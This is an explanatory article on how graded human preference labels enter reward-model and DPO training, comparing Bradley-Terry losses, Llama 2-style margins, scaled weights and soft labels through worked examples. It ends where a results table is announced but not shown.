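# Graded preference labels and margins in training reward models

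## How comparisons and grades become scores

A reward model is a program, usually adapted from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how good people find the response. Developers of AI assistants fit reward models to human judgements and then use the scores to train the assistant, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Often the rater also grades how much better it is, on a coarse scale such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The pick has had a standard mathematical interpretation for about seventy years, but there are several competing interpretations of the grade, which lead to different scores.

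### Why raters compare

Telling which of two answers is better is usually easier than writing a good one. Lambert (2026) gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing can also be easier than scoring. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed non-expert raters pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In some domains, the raters found it easier to choose between clips than to give a clip an absolute score, and their choices were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

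Comparing two responses directly can also reveal differences that a rating scale misses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked raters to score each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then say which of the two was better. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

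Developers typically build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. In best-of-N sampling, the assistant writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers also use scores to filter large pools of training data, which means comparing responses to different prompts.

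### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and it remains the usual link between choices and scores. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the score gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A gap of zero means an even chance. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if A wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. Each further 1.10 triples the odds, first to 9 to 1 (a 90% win rate) and then to 27 to 1 (about 96%). Elo ratings in chess turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in the same way.

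The probability in the formula has to refer to a population of raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the relevant group would prefer one response to the other. A typical training set compares each response with only one other, so for most pairs this probability can't be measured directly. The reward model has to infer it from similar text it was trained on.

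Training uses the log-loss. For each comparison, with $s_w$ the winner's score and $s_l$ the loser's, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.29 when the winner leads by 1.10, and 1.39 when the winner trails by 1.10. Each comparison moves the gap towards the observed winner, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave the other result. Suppose four raters judge one pair and three choose A. If the model's current probability for A is $p$, the three votes for A push the gap up with a total gradient of $3(1-p)$, and the fourth pushes it down with a gradient of $p$. These balance at $p = 3/4$, so the gap settles at ln 3, or about 1.10. If all four had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

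Raters also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, and the plain formula doesn't account for this. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps any predicted win rate at 95%.

### Where zero lies and what one unit means

Adding the same constant $c$ to the scores of both responses does not change the gap between them, because $(s_A + c) - (s_B + c) = s_A - s_B$. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 therefore give the same probability, and the same loss, as scores of 102.1 and 101.0. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and the training data still cannot determine it. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by shifting the rewards to an average of zero.

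Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift does no harm in reinforcement learning either. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained assistant gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{s/\beta}$. Adding $c$ to every score multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

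The same paper uses this fact to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score of a response gives $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained language model gives the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The prompt-only term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore uses $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Since DPO keeps the loss and changes only where the score comes from, most ideas about grades in reward modelling have a counterpart in DPO.

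Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does matter when responses are compared across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%. Subtracting from each score the average score of some separately generated responses to the same prompt preserved every ranking within a prompt. However, it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected set for all six open reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise preferences, and two of those three had the largest drops. Their raw scores evidently contained useful information about the prompt, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not train models to include it.

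The size of one unit comes from the raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, start from a simple picture: every response has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias to each value, and the rater picks whichever total is higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve, a little heavier in the tails than the normal one), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. A normal distribution gives a close cousin, the Thurstone model. Now let the biases vary more or less widely, and call their spread the noise scale $b$. The formula becomes

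$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)/b}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the true values. A true difference of 2 with a noise scale of 1 gives an 88% win rate, and so does a true difference of 4 with a noise scale of 2. Win-loss data cannot separate the two cases. The score absorbs $b$, and one unit of score means one noise scale of the raters who supplied the data. A gap of 1.10 therefore says that three raters in four would pick A. It leaves open whether A is much better or only reliably a little better.

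Sun and colleagues argue that distorted gaps between scores matter little, because optimising an assistant requires only that responses be ranked in the right order. That is true for best-of-N sampling. The argument seems weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty, which multiplies the odds of response A over response B by $e^{(s_A - s_B)/\beta}$, so a distorted gap produces a different assistant even when the order is perfect.

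### Grades

Raters who say how much better a response is supply something that a bare choice lacks. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each rater chose one of seven options. Six of them name a winner and a grade, and each has a numerical code:

| Grade | Code if the first response wins | Code if the second wins |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | −1 | 1 |
| Better | −2 | 2 |
| Much better | −3 | 3 |

The sign gives the direction of the preference and the size gives its strength. The seventh option, coded −100, rejects both responses and is for pairs so bad that naming a winner is pointless. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. A pair can still score zero, but only through averaging. The team took the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded their mean, so that −1, −1 and 1 became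 0. About 22% of pairs scored zero, and the team dropped them from training. Other collectors do allow ties. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one.

The codes 1, 2 and 3 are labels on an ordinal scale, which means the categories have an order but no known distances between them. The HelpSteer2 data support the order. Slight preferences went most often with a one-point difference between the responses' separate helpfulness ratings, and strong preferences went overwhelmingly with a difference of three or four points. These differences don't establish the distances between the codes, because the helpfulness ratings are also ordered categories.

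Different groups of raters may also use the same words differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor with over 40,000 pairs, kept the seven options but hired raters through two companies. The final grades clustered near −2 and 2 on general, science and coding prompts, where Scale AI managed the raters, and near 0 on multilingual prompts, where a company called Translated did. Wang and colleagues suspect that one company trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts, but they allow that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. If the first explanation is right, "better" from one group may mean about what "slightly better" means from the other, and no single set of scores for the grades would suit both groups.

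### Three senses of calibration

A score is calibrated when its predictions match what happens. People use "calibrated" for three separate checks, and a model can pass one and fail another.

The score gap between two responses implies a win probability. If it implies an 80% chance that people prefer response A, they should prefer A about 80% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) checked this by plotting the higher-scored response's win rate at each score gap alongside the Bradley-Terry curve. This mattered because the scores were going to be used as rewards, and a gain in reward should then translate into a predictable win rate. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converted the score gaps of language-model judges into probabilities and found that the worst-calibrated judge, Qwen3.5-27B,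 matched the human choice about 10 percentage points less often than its probabilities implied.

A reward model can also be tested on whether it predicts the grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", as well as the winner. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons with seven levels, from −3 to 3. Their best model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. These hit rates are a rougher test than checking whether comparisons given a 30% chance of "much better" turn out that way 30% of the time.

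A reward-model score of 2 should indicate about the same quality for any prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, had three people rate each answer on a seven-point scale and plotted the average reward-model score against the ratings. It found the scores well calibrated overall and therefore used them to measure the quality of single answers, although the reward model had been trained only on pairs. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would ruin this calibration but leave the win probabilities unchanged.

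### One pair, four raters

Take a single pair. Four raters judge it. Three say that A is slightly better, and one says that B is much better.

Counting choices gives A a 75% win rate and a gap of 1.10 in A's favour. Averaging the codes gives (−1 − 1 − 1 + 3) / 4 = 0, a tie. The tie depends on coding "much better" as 3. A would win if it were coded as 2 and B if it were coded as 5, although the order of the grades would be the same. The HelpSteer2 procedure of keeping the three most similar judgements would discard the dissenting one and record that A is slightly better, with no sign that anyone disagreed.

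There are four main accounts of what the grades in such a case should do to the scores:

- A grade is a required gap: the better the winner, the larger the lead, or margin, that the training loss demands, as in *Llama 2*.
- A grade is a weight or a probability: it makes a comparison count for more, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, or replaces the plain win with a soft label such as 0.75 or 0.95.
- A grade is an ordered category: the score gap falls between thresholds that the model learns from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues propose.
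- A grade is a detail best left out: the model trains on the winner alone, which Lambert describes as the most common practice.

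## A grade as a required gap in score

The margin came into reward modelling with *Llama 2* in 2023. Meta's raters picked the better of two responses and then graded the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The Bradley-Terry loss ignores the grade. Meta wanted the scores to lie further apart when the responses did, so it subtracted a number, the margin, from the score gap inside the loss:

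$$-\ln \sigma(s - m)$$

Here $s$ is the winner's lead, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $m$ depends on the grade. With a margin of 3, training treats a winner that leads by 4 as if it led by 1. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s, also use a margin to keep two classes a set distance apart.

### The Llama 2 experiment

Meta compared small margins, large margins and the plain loss on its helpfulness reward model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose.

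| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

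The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the strongest grade and lowered it by 0.2 on the weakest. Over all pairs, each set of margins raised accuracy by about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs. On that many pairs, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The differences between the three reward models have less sampling error than that because all three were tested on the same pairs. But the overall gain is small, and Meta gave no error bars.

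Meta could defend the margin on the grounds that it helped most on pairs of clearly different responses, where the company argued that accuracy matters most for improving the assistant. But those pairs became scarcer as the assistant improved. Raters had more trouble telling its responses apart, and the share of "significantly better" grades fell while "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply. Pairs in that last group have a margin of zero, so the margin affected a smaller share of each new batch.

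The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, splitting their histogram into two clusters, and the large margin did this more than the small one. Meta took this as a reason to invest in calibrating its scores, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. Its pipeline already rescaled the scores before reinforcement learning, but rescaling corrects their spread without merging the two clusters.

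Meta dropped the margin a year later, in Llama 3, and Wang and colleagues found little or no gain from margins of 1, 2 and 3 on HelpSteer2-Preference.

### What the margin does during training

"Required gap" is a loose description, because nothing stops a reward model from leaving a pair short of its margin. What the margin changes is how hard each comparison pushes the gap. Differentiating the loss gives a push of size

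$$\sigma(m - s)$$

When a pair's winner already leads by 1, the push to widen the gap is 0.27 with no margin, 0.50 with a margin of 1, 0.73 with a margin of 2 and 0.88 with a margin of 3. The push never exceeds 1. It is 0.50 whenever the gap equals the margin, and it shrinks as the gap grows further but never reaches zero.

The margin sets a soft minimum on the gap in score but no maximum. If a rater graded a pair "slightly better", with a margin of 1, and the reward model already scores the two responses 5 apart, the loss still pushes them further apart, though with a gradient of only 0.02. "Slightly better" also implies "not much better", but the margin loss doesn't use that information. A "slightly better" pair can therefore end up with a wider gap than a "much better" pair while the loss stays close to zero.

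Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *APLOT* that the plain loss lets a reward model overfit the easy pairs while still separating similar responses poorly. A margin might help because every pair whose gap is below it keeps at least half of the maximum push, so training keeps working on the pairs the model has not yet separated.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, make a more general case for requiring a gap. Training minimises the log-loss, but the goal is a low ranking error, which is how often the worse response gets the higher score. They prove that a low loss does not ensure a low ranking error, using a pair of responses so alike that no reward model of a given type can score them more than 0.01 apart. If raters always prefer the first response, the best available model has a gap of 0.01 and a loss of 0.688. A model that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of 0.693,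 which is nearly as low, but it has not learned to rank the pair, and Mohri and Zhong count equal scores as an error. A model can therefore have almost the lowest possible loss and still have the highest possible ranking error. They also prove that the plain loss gives no useful guarantee for any family of models for which such pairs exist, which they argue includes neural networks, and that a minimum gap restores the guarantee.

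This is the best theoretical argument for margins, but a margin helps only if the model can reach it, as the same pair illustrates. With a margin of 1 in the loss, the zero model has a loss of 1.313 and the best model 1.306, so the difference has grown only from 0.005 to 0.007. Because of this limit, Mohri and Zhong prove only an approximate guarantee for the loss with a subtracted margin, and much of their analysis concerns the trade-off between the size of the margin and a model's capacity to satisfy it.

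Their theorem also concerns a single margin for every pair and does not involve grades. They regard a uniform margin as crude because it pushes the model to separate two responses even when they mean the same thing. Their remedy, a version of DPO, scales the margin with the semantic distance between the responses. In their experiments on two public preference datasets, it beat both plain DPO and a variant with a fixed margin, and they report a head-to-head win rate of 58.5% for the quality of the text it produced. Semantic distance is not the same as a difference in quality, since two solutions to a sum may differ only in one digit that makes one of them wrong.

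Li and colleagues compute each margin from the reward model's measure of how similar the two responses are and its current score gap between them, with larger margins for harder, more similar pairs. For near-identical responses, they would set a high margin where Mohri and Zhong would set one close to zero. They use no human grades, and they also report better accuracy than the plain loss, on both familiar and new kinds of data. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) takes a position between the two, arguing that the best margin separates good responses from bad ones without penalising subtle differences too heavily. It also replaces human grades, using the reward model's own confidence instead.

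The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, and both sets of results may be correct. But if margins can help both when they grow with similarity and when they shrink with it, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a grade means a required gap. Some of the gain may come from pushing scores further apart, whatever the grade. The natural control in the Llama 2 experiment would have been a fixed margin for every pair, with the same average size, but Meta compared its two sets of graded margins only with no margin.

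### Pairs on which raters disagree

The margin has its largest effect on the scores when raters disagree. Suppose many raters judge one pair, the odds of choosing A over B are $\rho$ to 1, and every vote carries the same margin $m$. The votes for A push the gap up with a total force proportional to $\rho\,\sigma(m-s)$, and the votes for B push it down with $\sigma(m+s)$. Setting the two equal and writing $u = e^s$ gives a quadratic equation:

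$$e^{-m}u^2 + (1-\rho)u - \rho e^{-m} = 0$$

With no margin, this factors into $(u-\rho)(u+1) = 0$, so $u = \rho$ and the gap is $\ln\rho$, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With 75% of votes for A ($\rho = 3$) and a margin of 1, the positive solution is $u = 5.94$ and the gap is 1.78 instead of 1.10. Applying the plain logistic formula to that gap gives A a win rate of 86% instead of 75%.

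| Actual win rate of A | Gap with no margin | Gap with a margin of 1 (win rate it implies) | Gap with a margin of 3 (win rate it implies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 (86%) | 3.70 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

When raters split evenly, the fitted gap in score stays at zero whatever the margin, because the two sides' pulls cancel. The margin inflates any majority. For large margins the gap is roughly $m + \ln(\rho - 1)$, so most of it comes from the margin and little from the votes. If 55% of raters prefer one response and every rater on both sides says "significantly better", the fitted gap corresponds to an 83% majority.

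Real training sets rarely have many votes on one pair. The calculation still applies to any group of pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish, because the model must give them all about the same gap in score. It gives the gap for an ideal fit, which real reward models don't reach, so the error in their actual scores has to be measured.

The running example has unequal margins. Three raters say that A is slightly better (margin 1) and one says that B is much better (margin 3). The same balance of forces gives

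$$e^{-m_A}u^2 + (1-\rho)u - \rho e^{-m_B} = 0$$

where $m_A$ is the margin on votes for A and $m_B$ the margin on votes for B. The gap comes out at 1.71 in A's favour. Had the dissenter said only "slightly better", it would have been 1.78. So the difference between a mild objection and a strong one is worth 0.07.

Worse, the gap is wider than the 1.10 that comes from ignoring the grades, so taking account of strength moved the score towards A even though the only strong opinion in the group was for B. This happens because the push from each vote is capped. At a gap of 1.71, a vote for B with a margin of 1 already has a push of 0.94, and raising the margin to 3 increases that only to 0.99. The three mild votes for A are well below the cap, and a margin of 1 roughly doubles the push from each, from 0.15 to 0.33. Even an infinite margin on the vote for B would reduce the gap only to 1.69.

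I'd expect most people who collect grades to want the opposite.

 Someone who asks raters for grades usually hopes that one strong objection will count for more than one mild one.

### The missing probability

The plain Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, and the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to one, but adding a positive margin makes the sum smaller. At a gap of 0 and a margin of 1, for example, the formula gives A and B a 27% chance each, which leaves 46% unassigned. The loss with a margin is therefore not a likelihood for a choice between two options.

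A model of ties from 1967 offers an answer. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses are not sharp enough to detect a small difference will express no preference, so the perceived difference has to pass a threshold before the judge names a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, restate the model in terms of score gaps. With a threshold $\alpha$,

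$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \sigma(s-\alpha), \qquad P(B\text{ wins}) = \sigma(-s-\alpha)$$

and a tie takes whatever probability remains. At a gap of 0 and a threshold of 1, the chance of a tie is 46%, exactly the missing amount. For a clear win, the Rao-Kupper loss is the margin loss with $m = \alpha$. The margin loss is thus a proper likelihood with one of its three outcomes left out.

Leaving out ties makes the estimated gap too large, because ties are evidence that the responses are close. Suppose the Rao-Kupper model is true with a threshold of 1 and the real gap between A and B is 0.76. Then A wins 44% of comparisons, B wins 15%, and 41% are ties. Fitting the full model to all three outcomes recovers the gap of 0.76. Without the ties, A leads by 3 to 1, and the plain loss gives a gap of 1.10. Using a margin of 1 on the same votes raises the estimate to 1.78.

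Chen and colleagues put the tie term back in a version of DPO. They set the threshold to ln 3, about 1.10, so two equally good responses tie half the time. Training widens the gap for a pair labelled as a win and drives it towards zero for a tied pair. In tests on translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO but not with the version that has a tie term. Their ties did not come from raters. In translation, for instance, they used the two candidate translations with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure.

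This justification holds only partly for graded data, because Rao and Kupper's threshold is the same for every judgement, while Llama 2's margin depends on the rater's grade. The term $\sigma(s-m)$ can still be the probability that the perceived gap exceeds $m$, but these events overlap, since a gap that exceeds 3 also exceeds 1 and 2. At a true gap of 3, the probabilities for margins of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which sum to 2.11, so they can't be the probabilities of three separate grades. For this reason, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, call their objectives "margin-exceedance surrogates" and say that an exact model of grades also needs boundaries between the categories. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, had already described a model with such boundaries, which reduces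 to Rao and Kupper's when there are three categories.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin loss comes with no account of how raters choose a grade, so a developer has to set the margins by hand and retune them whenever the grading scale changes. The margins cannot be learned freely during training either, because the loss $-\ln\sigma(s-m)$ always falls when $m$ falls, so $m$ would decrease without bound. A proper likelihood would prevent this, because giving more probability to one grade leaves less for the others.

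### Margins in DPO

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so a margin fits into it in the same way. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call the margin an offset and the method ODPO. They derive it from the noisy-score model behind the Bradley-Terry formula. In that model, the winner's noisy score beats the loser's by more than an offset $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(s - \Delta)$, where $s$ is the winner's score minus the loser's before noise is added. ODPO maximises this probability.

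The score in DPO is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so for the gap to reach a margin of $\Delta$, the trained model's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser must be $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times the starting model's. With an offset of 1, this factor is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so margins that are mild at one setting can be extreme at another. Response length also affects the gap, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces). Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide by the number of tokens in one version of their method.

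Amini and colleagues took a numerical score for each response and set the offset to the logarithm of the difference, rather than using a fixed table of margins. The offset is negative whenever the difference is less than 1. In their first experiment, which steered a small language model (GPT-2 Large) towards positive film reviews, the scores came from a sentiment classifier and ran from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. A positive review paired with a negative one therefore got an offset between 0 and 0.69, and two reviews with the same sentiment got an offset below −0.69. A negative offset weakens the push. If two positive reviews score 1.95 and 1.85, the offset is −2.3, and the push at a gap of zero falls from 0.50 to 0.09. Much of ODPO's effect in this experiment was therefore to weaken the push on similar pairs, and it pushed distinct pairs only a little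 harder than DPO does.

To test ODPO, Amini and colleagues trained many models at different settings and plotted how positive the reviews were against how far each model had drifted from its starting point. They then looked at the models that no other model beat on both measures. ODPO had produced all of these with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

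Only the third experiment used human judgements. Raters had scored summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between two summaries' scores. A one-point difference gives an offset of zero, which is the same as plain DPO, and the largest difference, six points, gives 1.79. GPT-4 compared summaries from the ODPO and DPO models on 100 test posts, at five levels of randomness in the models' output. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%.

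## A grade as a weight or a probability

A margin sits inside the Bradley-Terry loss, next to the score gap. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the grade outside, where it multiplies the whole term:

$$-m\ln\sigma(s)$$

Here $s$ is again the winner's lead, and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues call this scaled Bradley-Terry. Tripling the loss on a comparison is the same as including that comparison three times in the training set, so the grade now sets how much a comparison counts and no longer fixes a distance between the two scores.

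### Counting a strong preference three times

In the running example, three raters say that A is slightly better and one says that B is much better. Let $p$ be the model's current probability that A wins. The three votes for A push the gap up with a total gradient of $3(1-p)$, and the one vote for B, which has a weight of 3, pushes it down with a gradient of $3p$. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, so the gap settles at 0 although 75% of the raters prefer A.

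More generally, suppose the odds of choosing A are $\rho$ to 1, the raters who choose A give it an average weight of $m_A$, and those who choose B give it $m_B$. The gap is then

$$\ln\rho + \ln(m_A/m_B)$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. The second is zero whenever the two camps use the same grades, so a 55% majority in which everybody gives the top grade stays a 55% majority. With weights between 1 and 3, the second term changes the gap by at most ln 3, or about 1.10.

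Unlike the margin loss, the scaled loss lets a strong objection count for much more than a mild one, but the score gap then no longer predicts choices. A strong objection counts for more because a vote with a weight of 3 can contribute a gradient of up to 3 with respect to the score gap.

Wang and colleagues defend their scaled loss with worked examples. When the winner of a "much better" pair already leads by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that the high margin loss could steer the model away from predictions it already gets right. This seems mistaken for the pair itself, because both losses push the gap wider, with gradients of magnitude 0.88 and 0.81. The losses differ more on bad errors. When the model puts the wrong response ahead by 3 on such a pair, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15, and the scaled loss has a gradient almost three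 times as large.

They also argue that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so a loss that gives slight preferences less weight should be less affected by those mistakes. This argument treats the grade as a sign of how reliable the label is.

Most training pairs have only one label, and for these the weight $m$ does not determine a final score gap $s$, because the loss $-m\ln\sigma(s)$ keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever $m$ is. The weight matters because training stops early (Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass through their data led to overfitting) and because one model has to fit all the pairs. Suppose a reward model can detect only the length of a response. In 60 of 100 comparisons the raters found the longer response slightly better, and in the other 40 they found the shorter one much better. Under the plain loss, the model learns to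 score long responses higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the loss is scaled by weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the totals are 60 for long responses and 120 for short ones, and the model learns to score short responses higher by ln 2, or 0.69.

Nobody measured the weights 1, 2 and 3, so Afsharrad and colleagues' objection to hand-set margins applies to these weights too. The choice of weights can reverse the result. In the running example, A would lead by 0.41 if "much better" had a weight of 2, but B would lead by 0.51 if it had a weight of 5.

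Weights can also come from sources other than grades. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each training pair extra weight would change a reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark, uses those estimates to choose a weight for each pair, and retrains the model to remove a bias towards surface features. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights human preference data for reward models because the data is noisy and comes from many sources. In both papers, the weight reflects how useful a pair is for training, so a pair with a large difference in quality could deserve a small weight if the model would learn nothing new from it.

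### A grade as a rate of agreement

The grade can instead serve as a forecast of how many people would make the same choice. The forecast is a soft label, a target probability $p$ that replaces the plain win:

$$-p\ln\sigma(s) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-s)$$

The push on the gap is now $p - \sigma(s)$, which is zero when the model's probability equals the label, at a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Afsharrad and colleagues give an example with four grades and credit the approach to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

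| Grade | Soft label | Gap it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A plain win label always pushes the scores further apart, since the predicted probability reaches 1 only at an infinite gap. Unlike a margin, a soft label can pull scores together as well as push them apart. If a model scores a "slightly better" pair 5 apart, the soft label pulls the scores together with a gradient of magnitude 0.24.

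Soft labels can also come from sources other than grades. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines them as estimates of the true preference probability and takes them from votes among several raters or from an AI judge's scores. Soft labels can express disagreement among raters. The follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), found that in samples of Apple's preference data, human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure.

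Soft labels should also help when the label is wrong, because a mistaken target of 0.75 does less damage than a mistaken target of 1. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels limited the harm from incorrect preference data, but on one subset they had almost no effect, while a margin helped slightly.

The weight and the probability are closer relatives than they look. The soft-label loss can be rewritten as

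$$(2p-1)\,[-\ln\sigma(s)] + (1-p)\,[-\ln\sigma(s)-\ln\sigma(-s)]$$

The first part is a scaled loss with weight $2p-1$, which is 0.5 for a label of 0.75 and 0.9 for a label of 0.95. The second part pulls the gap towards zero, as a tie would. A soft label is therefore a weighted win plus a partial tie, and the tie's share is larger for milder grades.

In the running example, let "slightly better" be 0.75 and "much better" be 0.95. Each of the three votes for A gives A a probability of 0.75, and the vote for B gives A a probability of 0.05. The average is 0.575, and the gap is 0.30. The same four votes now have four different gaps:

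| Loss | Gap in A's favour | Win rate for A it implies | Gap if the dissenter had said "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, winner only | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 1.71 | 85% | 1.78 |
| Scaled, weight of 1 or 3 | 0 | 50% | 1.10 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.30 | 57.5% | 0.51 |

The fitted gap in the bottom right entry is oddly small. All four raters say "slightly better", three of them for A, and their choices alone imply a gap of 1.10, more than twice the fitted one. The soft label discounts A's lead twice, once because a quarter of the raters chose B and again because every vote for A already allows for 25% disagreement.

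### When a soft label is right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a condition under which this double discount doesn't arise in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Each graded label is a number between 0 and 1, and its average over raters must equal the share of the whole population that prefers the first response. Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel. Liu and colleagues call this condition the wisdom of the crowd.

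The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average over raters depends only on the average label. Two grading scales that both satisfy this assumption therefore have the same expected loss for every reward model, and with unlimited data they would lead to the same scores.

With limited data, the finer scale helps because its labels vary less. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A scale that allows ties can have the same average with labels of 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%, which lowers the variance to 0.06.

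Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. A lower value means a tighter guarantee that a low loss on the training data will carry over to new data. They prove that no graded scale that meets the assumption has a higher complexity than binary labels, and that the exact population share gives the lowest. The proof uses the fact that you can turn a graded label into a binary one by tossing a coin with the label as its chance of heads. The toss adds noise but no information, which can only raise the complexity or leave it unchanged. The theorem also covers DPO, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

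To test the theory, they needed the same comparisons labelled on several scales. They took a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs and discarded its labels. A strong reward model with 27 billion parameters scored every response, and they converted the gap between each pair's scores into a probability, which they treated as the true population share. From these probabilities they drew binary labels, three-level labels (0, 0.5, 1) and five-level labels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1). They trained each of two small models five times on each set of labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

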